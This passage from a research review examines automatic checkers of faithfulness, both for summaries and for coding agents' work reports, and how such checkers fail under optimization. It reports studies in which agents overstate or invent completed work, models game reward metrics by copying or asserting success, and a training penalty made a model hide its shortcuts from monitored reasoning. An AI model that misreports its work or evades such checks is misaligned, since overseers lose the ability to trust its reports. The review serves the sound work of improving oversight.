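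Changes in opposite directions also offset each other in the averages. When the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, UniEval was among the three least stable metrics on both law and fiction, although negation accounts for some of that instability. Overall, MiniCheck and UniEval performed best. But the researchers did not deliberately add errors, so the test measures how stable the metrics are under rewording, not how well they detect false claims in long documents.

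#### The amount of context

Retrieving more context raised most scores. On legal summaries, AlignScore's average was 0.36 when each retrieved passage was a single sentence, 0.52 when it included one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.64 with two on each side. Scores from the two versions of SummaC hardly changed. MiniCheck accepts up to 32,000 tokens, so it received whole documents in the main experiment, where its score for the legal summaries was 0.84. Its score was 0.53 when it received retrieved passages with one neighbouring sentence on each side.

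These higher scores are probably more accurate, since people wrote the summaries. But there were no known unfaithful summaries for comparison, and a metric that became more lenient with every added sentence would produce the same increase. AlignScore's average crossed 0.5 without any change to a summary or its source, so a threshold chosen for one passage length can't be carried over to another.

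#### Broad claims

Mujahid and colleagues also examined claims that condense many passages. They measured how broad a claim is by its average similarity to all *n* sentences of the source:

breadth = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ cos(*e*ⱼ, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ⱼ and *e*ᵢ are the embeddings of the claim and of a source sentence, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is higher for more similar embeddings. As breadth increased, scores fell on legal text, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore, and fell less on fiction. On science, scores often rose, perhaps because several papers had repeated the claims that were similar to many sentences.

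Without labels, nobody can be sure that the broad legal claims were as faithful as the narrow ones. If they were, the metrics penalized them for having scattered evidence. An agent's report is full of broad claims like "Refactored the payment module", which may cover fifty edits. A metric with this bias would favour narrow claims like "Renamed one variable", and therefore reports that give the overseer less information.

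### Legal documents and code

Other evidence on legal text suggests that LLM judges do better than the older metrics, but not best on faithfulness. *CourtPressGER* (2025) compares press releases that models wrote about German court decisions. FactCC gave three systems almost identical scores, from 0.49 to 0.51. An LLM judge rated their factual accuracy from 5.0 to 8.1 and ranked them in the same order as the human evaluation. Part of FactCC's problem is that a good press release includes context from outside the decision, which a strict faithfulness metric should reject.

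*AppellateGen* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with those of four legal experts on 50 appeal judgments written by models. The correlation was 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for reasoning and 0.63 for the application of the law, but only 0.45 for factual consistency, which is what a faithfulness check has to assess. The texts were judgments, however, not summaries.

Some detectors for software text use the structure of the source. *ETF* (2024) checks a summary of a program by tracing the parts of the code that the summary names. The method needs a parser, a program that breaks code into its components, and good parsers don't exist for every language. An agent's log is even harder to parse because it mixes several languages with command output and ordinary prose. Finding a function in the code also doesn't show that it worked when the agent ran it.

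*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) finds that error patterns vary between sections of a bug report, and proposes a detector that identifies which section an error affects. A similar approach would suit agent logs, whose entries are already divided into messages, tool calls and results. A checker that used those labels could exclude "I won't delete any files" as evidence because it comes from the agent's own message.

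### Reading the whole record

Many current language models can take in a whole record of 100,000 tokens or more, so they don't need retrieval to avoid truncation. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well they check summaries of that much text. It uses Chinese and English fiction in four lengths, with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries at each. Some of the errors arose when models wrote the summaries, and other models inserted the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy:

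| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

Some models got worse as the text grew, but DeepSeek-v4-flash didn't. The two longest text lengths have only 100 summaries each. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval is 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's lower score may be due to chance. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

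MiniCheck, which held up well in the stress test, scored 50% at the shortest length and 31% at the longest. It fell below 50% because it often failed to return a usable score, which counted as a wrong answer. The small Qwen model improved greatly with training, even at lengths missing from its training data. But the same process produced the training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise artificial errors.

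The labels are also more lenient than the all-claims rule. Summaries received a consistency score from 0 to 5, and 3 or higher counted as faithful, so a summary with a small error could pass. On long texts, the models sometimes misread the source or rejected sentences only because they used different words. They also sometimes failed to connect a series of actions or conversations with a correct general statement about them, which shows that the problem of condensed claims can occur even when a model has the whole text.

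*LongNovel* also compares full reading with a form of retrieval that splits the summary into short segments and passes it only if every segment passes. Retrieval raised GPT-5.2's accuracy slightly, from 81% to 83% at 64,000 tokens and from 74% to 75% at 100,000. At the same lengths, DeepSeek-v3's accuracy fell from 68% to 51% and from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing. This is probably because errors accumulate over many decisions.

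#### Finding facts in legal files

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested models on even longer records, the files of US civil rights cases, which ran from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models had to extract 26 kinds of fact, such as the filing date and the terms of any settlement. A checker has to find the same facts before it can compare them with a summary, although extracting them isn't itself a faithfulness check.

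The best method, which gave GPT-4.1 the whole file and asked about one kind of fact at a time, scored 46.9 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it extracted the facts from an expert's summary of the case. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the models differ and the expert had already selected what matters. But a model that can accept a long file clearly doesn't use it as easily as a short text.

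Dou and colleagues also had models read the files in 16,000-token pieces while updating a list of facts. The best model found many of the facts but scored only 38.8, because incorrect entries tended to stay on the list. A set of search agents, which could open parts of a document or search every document for a text pattern, scored 43.5 with a smaller model and 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1 used.

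Searching for exact patterns helps check a claim such as "No files were deleted". Unlike retrieval by similarity, it can cover every entry in a log, so it would find each use of a known deletion command. But it would miss a script that deleted files in a way nobody thought to search for.

#### Noticing what is missing

A model that reads the whole log can also check this claim by looking for a deletion, and models are good at finding things that stand out but worse at noticing gaps. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On code changes from GitHub, the best F1 was 40%, though the two texts together averaged a few thousand tokens. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, the three models they tested this way scored at least 86%.

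"I read every file" is this harder kind of claim, because the checker has to compare a list of files with the log and notice which file the agent never opened. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is how language models direct attention, since a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved F1 by 35.7% on average. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 40% figure is out of date, but the remedy is still useful. A program can list every file and mark those with no matching read, so that the model doesn't have to notice the gap.

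Looking for omissions by checking a list of expected items doesn't always work so well. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for clinical notes by listing the facts from each consultation and checking whether the note contained them. At a usable rate of false alarms, the best method caught little more than a third of the notes with an omission. Files are easier to list than medical facts because a computer already keeps an exact list of them.

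Reading the whole record avoids truncation and the risk that retrieval misses relevant passages, but the model still has to combine scattered evidence correctly. Even a model that accepts a million tokens can't read the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues studied all at once, so a checker would have to split the log, search it or rely on summaries of its parts.

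## Tests of automatic checkers on the logs of AI agents

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested language models as checkers of coding agents' work reports. In September, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that their model agreed so poorly with labels assigned by hand that they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. But Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and raised few false alarms. Both studies used logs from the same public collection, so the source of the data doesn't explain the difference in results.

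### SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of logs from developers' sessions with coding agents. Some developers record their sessions with Entire, an open-source tool that stores the logs alongside the code. A program searches GitHub for public repositories that contain such logs and downloads them. Each log contains the user's prompts, the agent's messages, and its tool calls with their results. The April 2026 release covered 205 repositories. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with about 2 million tool calls.

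These are real projects, and the users often object to what the agent did. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. So a researcher can sometimes learn from the rest of a session that an earlier claim was wrong.

However, the collection isn't a representative sample of agents' work. It covers early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their sessions, and it contains no private company code. About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code and 16% from Entire's own repository. If a user throws away everything the agent produced, the log never reaches the repository, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

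The sessions are also moderate in length. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, the median session had 59 tool calls and the median report made four claims. These sessions are much shorter than the run with 79 sub-agents, which produced 13 million tokens.

### A judge that was too lenient

To measure how much of an agent's work its final message covers, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to link each claim in the message to the actions behind it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, extracted the claims. Simple rules then settled the easy ones, which made up 45% of the total. For example, if a claim named a file, the rules looked for a log entry with the same name. For nearly all the other claims, a language model judged whether a list of candidate actions from the session supported the claim.

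To test the judge, the researchers hand-coded 99 of the claims it had assessed, without looking at its verdicts. For each claim, they coded whether any action in the log supported it.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge and the hand coder agreed on 55 claims (56%), for a kappa of only 0.185. The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the hand coder 36%. Of the 66 claims that the judge accepted, the hand coder found 37 unsupported. The judge flagged 41% of the claims that the hand coder found unsupported.

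The claims that the hand coder rejected were plainly unsupported by the logs. One agent reported "Created PR #117", but its log showed only commands that inspected an automated test run. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push.

These figures come from a small and unusual sample. The published 95% confidence interval for kappa is 0.109 to 0.262, but applying the standard formula to the table gives about 0.03 to 0.34. The researchers left out every claim that the rules had settled and stratified the sample by the judge's verdict. The 67% therefore partly reflects the sampling and doesn't estimate the share of claims the judge would pass overall.

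Stratified sampling doesn't explain the judge's low agreement with the hand coder, though. Suppose the hand coder would still agree with the judge on 44% of the claims it passes and 79% of those it rejects, as in the table. Kappa would be 0.23 if the judge passed half of all claims, and 0.13 if it passed 80% of them.

A more serious problem is that many of the claims were borderline. When the researchers first coded the same 99 claims as supported, partly supported or unsupported, 77% of the judgements were "partly supported". They then switched to a forced choice between two answers. They don't report that a second person coded the claims by hand, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed.

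### How often work reports are unfaithful

The best estimate of how often agents misreport their work comes from Yang and colleagues, who found misreporting in 37.24% of 435 work reports. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. One author compared every claim with the conversation and tool records that preceded the report, and another checked the labels.

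With 435 reports, sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. Missing evidence probably makes the estimate too low. If the log didn't contain enough to settle a claim, the annotators left it unresolved, and a report whose only problem was an unresolved claim counted as having no problems. The sample also took only one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected.

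Transluce got a similar figure from the same collection in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), using Claude Opus 5 as a judge. The judge looked for "overselling", statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better verified than the log showed. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling, meaning flagrant or serious in its consequences, in 1.8%.

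The two percentages are hard to compare because they were counted differently. Transluce's judge checked every message to the user in a session, along with texts such as descriptions of proposed code changes, and flagged the session if it found a single misleading claim, even one the agent later corrected. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session, but counted any unfaithful claim, including harmless ones. Transluce's figure also depends on its judge's accuracy. The team refined the judge's instructions by reading flagged cases and comparing its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, but doesn't report how often the verdicts matched the labels.

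Transluce's second result shows that neither figure can be assumed to hold elsewhere. On 3,627 of its own coding sessions, the same judge found overselling in just 5.7%. The users, tasks and models all differed, so the comparison can't show why the rate was so much lower.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a model could find the unfaithful claims they had labelled. Their detector, FaithDetector, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the log up to that point, but nothing later, such as a user's complaint. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with its evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the researchers' taxonomy of reporting errors, so it checks, for example, whether a result belongs to the right version of the program or whether a completed task covers everything the user asked for.

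For comparison, the same model received the same reports and logs with a single question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It could read and search the log, but had no taxonomy, list of claims or answer format.

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful and 1,872 faithful, which gives the counts and kappas below:

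| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision of flags | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.86 | 0.61 |

*Macro-F1* averages two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for finding faithful ones. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

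In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the discrepancy, while the check that used a plain request found no clear unfaithful claims in the summary.

Yang and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't isolate the taxonomy's contribution to the improvement. FaithDetector also has to go through the report claim by claim. A model that receives an open question can mention the two or three worst problems and stop, and the researchers counted every claim it didn't mention as passed. The taxonomy also defines "unfaithful" as the annotators understood it, while the plain request doesn't define the term. A third version, with a definition and a claim-by-claim procedure but no taxonomy, would have helped to separate these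 effects.

In the study of coding-agent failures that supplied the cases for the taxonomy, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract episodes in which an agent and its user came into conflict, then had the same model check whether the evidence supported each one. The second pass rejected 46% of the 29,896 extracted episodes. Some of the rejected episodes listed faults that the user had never complained about. Others attributed a failure to the agent when the relevant files or tool calls were missing from the log. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% as genuine.

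### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result:

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Instructions | Decide whether the actions support a given claim | Plain request, or claim-by-claim checks guided by a taxonomy |
| Evidence | Candidate actions from the session | The full conversation and tool records before the report |
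| Claims | 99 that simple rules couldn't settle | 2,356 of all kinds that the annotators could settle |
| Unfaithful means | No action in the log supports the claim | The log contradicts the claim, or the claim goes beyond it |
| Kappa | 0.185 | 0.61 and 0.86 |

The taxonomy can't be the main reason, because GPT-6 Astra reached 0.61 without it.

The choice of claims probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. For every 99 claims that went to the judge, the rules settled about 85. Suppose the judge would have agreed with the hand coder on every one of those. The kappa for all 184 claims would then depend on how many of the easy ones were supported, but it could not exceed about 0.53. That is still below the result for the plain request. (The calculation treats the 99 claims as typical of those the judge saw, which the stratified sampling makes uncertain.)

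The two studies' claims are harder to compare because the labelling rules differed. One agent reported adding 62 new tests, but its log showed only a handful of file edits and no action that established the number. The hand coder had to label the claim either supported or unsupported. Yang and colleagues could have left such a claim unresolved, and they excluded unresolved claims from their test. They also told their annotators that the absence of a test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful. If most of the 99 claims were borderline, as the earlier three-way coding suggests, many might have been left out of Yang and colleagues' test.

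The remaining explanations are the model and its access to the log, both of which differed between the two studies. A better model and more evidence would each probably improve the results, but these data can't show how much each contributed. Running both models on both sets of claims, once with the candidate actions and once with the full log, would separate the two effects and cost little.

#### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

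Mohammadi (2026) separated some of these factors in *trajectory-judge*, using an artificial customer-service desk. A script handles refund requests correctly, and a program then introduces one fault into a run, such as refunding the wrong amount, so every label is exact. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

Recall alone can mislead, because a judge that flags many correct runs will also catch many faults by accident. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the original, correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty versions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both equally often scores 0.

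For four kinds of fault, the agent's final reply to the customer stayed the same. On these, a model with 14 billion parameters performed as follows:

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The zero was unavoidable because the judge saw identical texts for the faulty and correct runs. The other two rows show that instructions matter even with the same model and evidence. The choice of model also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, given the same instructions to check each step, flagged all 100 correct runs.

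The most relevant result for work reports concerns a fifth kind of fault, in which the program added an invented promise to the final reply. The judge that had caught every fault in the first four groups caught only 9 of these 50. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three almost never. As instructed, it checked the agent's steps, but it didn't check the reply against them. A monitor that reliably finds bad actions can therefore miss false statements about actions. Both models are small, and a frontier model may not have this weakness, but anyone who reuses an action monitor to check reports should test for it.

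### Threats to the favourable result

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on a natural sample of reports rather than on artificial errors, gave it nothing that came after the report, and excluded sessions they had used during development. These are strengths of the design, but there are several reasons to expect lower performance elsewhere.

One author labelled the summaries, and a second author verified the labels. Someone who sees a colleague's verdict and reasons first is likely to agree more often than someone who judges independently. The researchers measured independent agreement when they sorted errors into types, but they report no such figure for the faithful and unfaithful labels in this test.

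The same team developed the taxonomy, wrote the detector's instructions and labelled the reports. The labels could therefore contain the same errors as the detector's output, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Such shared errors would favour FaithDetector in the comparison with the plain request, which didn't include the team's definitions.

The scoring covers only the claims that the annotators listed. An unfaithful claim that both the annotators and the detector overlooked doesn't count as a miss, and a false alarm about any other part of the report doesn't lower the detector's precision.

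Excluding unresolved claims also makes the task easier. An overseer still has to decide what to do about them, and a detector that returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful" will label them anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 300 such claims, half of them unfaithful, and that the detector caught half of the unfaithful ones. Its recall would fall from 87% to 78%. The exclusions also removed 26 of the 435 reports from the final comparison.

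The taxonomy and the test both come from public coding projects in SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues say that performance in company settings, with different tools and access rules, remains untested. They report one overall result rather than separate results for short and long logs, so their results don't show whether recall falls as logs get longer. They tested only work reports. A monitoring summary may cover many sessions, which makes the evidence for each claim more scattered.

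The result still has some value despite these problems. Even the plain request caught about 60% of the unfaithful claims and flagged 4% of the faithful ones, and no obvious labelling problem would explain the difference between that and the September judge's performance. But the 86.98% figure was measured only on settled claims in one collection, using one team's definitions.

### Checkers on other agent logs

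The closest thing to a replication outside SWE-chat is also favourable. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 1,532 pairs of tasks to find out when agents deceive their users. One example tests whether an agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist. Claude Fable 5 judged the runs. Volunteers checked 100 of them, with five people for each, and the judge matched their combined verdict on 97.

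That is a strong result for a current model, on logs that include tool use, coding and long tasks. But the judge's task was easier than that of an overseer's checker would be. The researchers had set out the relevant facts of each case in advance and made sure the log was sufficient to assess the agent's behaviour. The judge also decided whether a whole run was deceptive, rather than checking each claim. Xu and colleagues give no kappa, so it's unclear how much of the 97% agreement could be due to chance. Most of the disagreements concerned concealment, where the judge was more likely than the volunteers to label a run deceptive.

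Automatic checkers did much worse in an earlier study, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which used simulated customer-service tasks where a program checks the final state of the database. An agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. The study tested whether five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish these false successes from real ones under five different prompts. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUC above 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), and supplying the full task specification didn't raise the best result above that level. Sessions with confident phrases about completion got much higher completion scores, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

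Most of the judge models are now old, and they were tested on a different question from faithfulness. For example, a program marks a task as failed if the agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, but the message "Your booking has been cancelled" is still a faithful report of that mistake. Advani labelled false successes by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases. A check of 100 of those labels by hand confirmed 92%, but some faithful reports of mistakes could remain among the false successes.

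Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in the logs, and it reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It could help a person choose which sessions to read first, as Advani recommends. But the classifier detects wording that accompanies false success in these tasks. It doesn't compare claims with the evidence, so it has the same weakness that controlled edits exposed in the older metrics.

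Some claims can't be settled from the log alone, because an entry that marks an action as completed doesn't prove that the system ended up in the intended state. A checker that sees only the log would have to accept such an entry or leave the claim unresolved, while someone with access to the system could check that state. In one part of *AgentSWE*, coding agents modified an existing agent, and the evaluators compared what the modified agent claimed while running with its recorded actions, the state of the system and the files it produced. They found a contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a working agent.

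## What happens when systems are trained or selected on the score

The fourth premise is that a score remains just as informative once developers optimize for it. Developers may use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. They may also generate several drafts and keep the one with the highest score, or try twenty prompts and keep the best. Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on reports by agents that nobody had trained to score well on it.

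A summary can score highly because it is faithful or because the metric overestimates its faithfulness. Training or selecting for high scores favours both kinds of summary.

### A small model of selection

Suppose that

score = faithfulness + error

where faithfulness is the share of a draft's claims that the record supports. One draft in a hundred contains something that the metric overrates. Only half of that draft's claims have support, but it scores 0.95, so its error is 0.45. The metric scores all the other drafts correctly. Of these, 60% have a faithfulness of 0.9 and the rest 0.5. Across randomly chosen drafts, the score's correlation with faithfulness is 0.97, so the metric would look excellent in an ordinary meta-evaluation.

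Now suppose a developer generates *n* drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If any of the drafts are overrated, the developer will keep an overrated one. When each draft independently has a 1% chance of being overrated, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Drafts | Average score of the winner | Average faithfulness of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
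| 16 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts makes the summary much more faithful. With more drafts, the score keeps rising but faithfulness falls, and the highest-scoring of 300 drafts is less faithful than one picked at random.

This depends on the error being rare but large enough to lift a draft's score above that of the best faithful draft. If the errors were small random noise, the winner's score would be too high, but selection would still improve faithfulness on average. Reinforcement learning can be worse than picking drafts because it can push the share of overrated outputs above 1%.

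### An entailment reward for news summaries

The best evidence on whether human ratings keep up with the score is from 2023. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward had two parts:

reward = (1 − α) × log *P*(entailed) + α × log(*p*ₒ / *p*ₜ)

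*P*(entailed) is an entailment model's probability that the summary follows from the article. The second part restrains the training. It compares the probability of the text under the original model, *p*ₒ, with its probability under the model in training, *p*ₜ, and so penalizes drifting away from the original. This is usually called a *KL penalty*. The researchers tried a weaker restraint (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2), and also changed how randomly the model chose its words. These are the results for their largest model:

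| | Before training | Stronger restraint | Weaker restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the entailment model accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Human raters: supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Human raters: salient | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Density (copying) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

With the weaker restraint, the score rose by 31 points and human ratings of support rose by 29, so the improvement was real. The summaries copied only slightly more.

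But the score was far too generous both before and after. At the end, the entailment model accepted 95% of the summaries, while the raters, whom the researchers had told to reject any slight deviation, accepted 57%. The entailment model rejected 36% of the summaries before training and 5% afterwards, while the raters rejected 73% and 43%. Even if all of its rejections were correct, it caught at most half of the unsupported summaries before training and at most an eighth afterwards. (This is a rough comparison, because the raters saw only 100 summaries from each model.)

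Training on a metric's score removes the errors that the metric detects, so most of the remaining errors are ones it misses. Of the 100 summaries from the model with the weaker restraint, 39 were rejected by a majority of raters. In 28 of these, the model added a detail that wasn't in the article, such as a name, number or job title, and the entailment model accepted most of them. A metric's recall on unfaithful claims therefore has to be measured again after training.

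The summaries also became less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the more restrained training in which the entailment model's verdict on a summary changed, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 cases the new summary had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth", and a summary about two people arrested on suspicion of manslaughter now left out the reason for the arrest. This seems not to have bothered the raters, who found the trained models' summaries more salient. But in an agent's work report, the dropped detail might be which test failed. The smallest model went much further and learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

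### Guiding a model while it writes

A developer can also use a metric to guide a summarizer as it writes, without training it. Harary and colleagues did this with their entailment model, which estimates at each step the probability *p* that the text so far, plus a candidate next token, is consistent with the article. If *p* is below 0.5, the method lowers the candidate's score by an amount proportional to log((1 − *p*)/*p*).

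The researchers scored the results with two other judges, MiniCheck and GPT-4.1. On the BBC articles, guidance raised a 3-billion-parameter model's MiniCheck score from 76.2 to 82.4, just above the 81.5 of an unguided 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1's grade for the small model rose from 3.34 to 3.59, slightly below the larger model's 3.63. Both scores therefore showed a real gain, but only MiniCheck's put the small model ahead. The researchers had also used MiniCheck scores to choose the 0.5 threshold, so it was not a fully independent judge. Settling which judge is right would require human ratings.

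### Copying to raise the score

The clearest recent failure involves question answering rather than summarization, though the answers also had to stick to a source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and some passages, then rewarded them for the share of sentences in the answer that the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported.

A model can raise this score by copying. If ρ is the share of sentences that it copies, and *s*c and *s*a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences with support, then

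score = *s*a + ρ × (*s*c − *s*a)

In one dataset, human labelers marked 12.2% of self-written sentences as unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that increases its copying from 30% to 80% of sentences raises its score from 0.91 to 0.96, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. A sentence counts as "empty" if the checker accepts it when given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

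| Training | Score | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Score only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| On pairs ranked by score | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

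Training on the score alone made the score nearly perfect, while the answers shrank to a fifth of their length and contained far fewer of the expected facts. With the KL penalty, the model copied about as much as before, but its refusals more than doubled. With the copying penalty, the model stopped copying but declined to answer most questions.

The problem arose partly because the training method gave every sentence in an answer the same credit. It generated eight answers to each question and reinforced every sentence in those that scored above the group's average. Of the sentences whose probability it changed, it reinforced 75.5% of the well-supported self-written ones, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

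Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that needed support from the passages and that the passages did support. They also compared individual sentences instead of whole answers. Human annotators found 24.8% of the resulting sentences unsupported, down from 33.2% for the original model. Two LLM judges preferred this method's answers to those from the ordinary reward with a KL penalty, but its score was lower (90.6 against 92.7, averaged over four models and five datasets), so a developer choosing between the two by score would have rejected it.

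The human annotators labelled support only for this method and the original model, so the study has no human measurement of how faithful the answers became under the plain reward. The models were also small, and most of the alternatives were trained only once. Copying is not always bad, since an overseer might welcome a report that quotes the log exactly, if it quotes the right parts.

Other rewards have produced similar results. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave a model +1 for each sentence of its reasoning that a checker found faithful to the source and −1 for each of the rest. The model learned to write correct steps that added no information. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models summarized what a service knew about its users, and one version of the reward depended on how confidently a user's actions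 could be predicted from the summary. The summaries came to focus on users' past activities and left out most of the other sources.

But training on a score doesn't always have such effects. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) used a reward for covering the right topics, which a model might have earned by repeating keywords. Two of the researchers read 200 of the trained models' summaries and found no such pattern.

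### Statements of success

A model can also learn to tell its evaluator that it has done well. Yang and colleagues describe two cases. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learning to predict what a tool would return to an agent began adding assurances of success to its predictions or repeating the grading criteria. This raised the judge's scores but did not make the predictions more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant started saying that its answer was helpful or even perfect. Its developers responded with a principle against the assistant judging its own performance.

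The judges in both cases were grading quality, not faithfulness to a record. A faithfulness checker should do better because it can compare a claim such as "All requirements are met" with the log, but the earlier tests with content-free sentences showed that some checkers don't. Judges also differ in how much praise affects their scores. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4, although more elaborate attacks succeeded. They warn that training on a judge that rewards claims of success without checking the records may reinforce false reports.

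### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a case in which training changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The details come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

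Over that run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible in this way, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

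If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. The shortcuts visible in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

The lesson applies only partly to summaries. Penalizing a text can remove the mention of a problem without fixing the problem, and this could happen to a work report as easily as to reasoning. But Google's penalty discouraged admitting a shortcut, while a faithfulness score doesn't, because a true admission is a supported claim. The score doesn't penalize omissions either, so if another part of the training punishes poor work, an agent can avoid that punishment without lowering its faithfulness score by leaving the shortcut out of its report.

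### Defences

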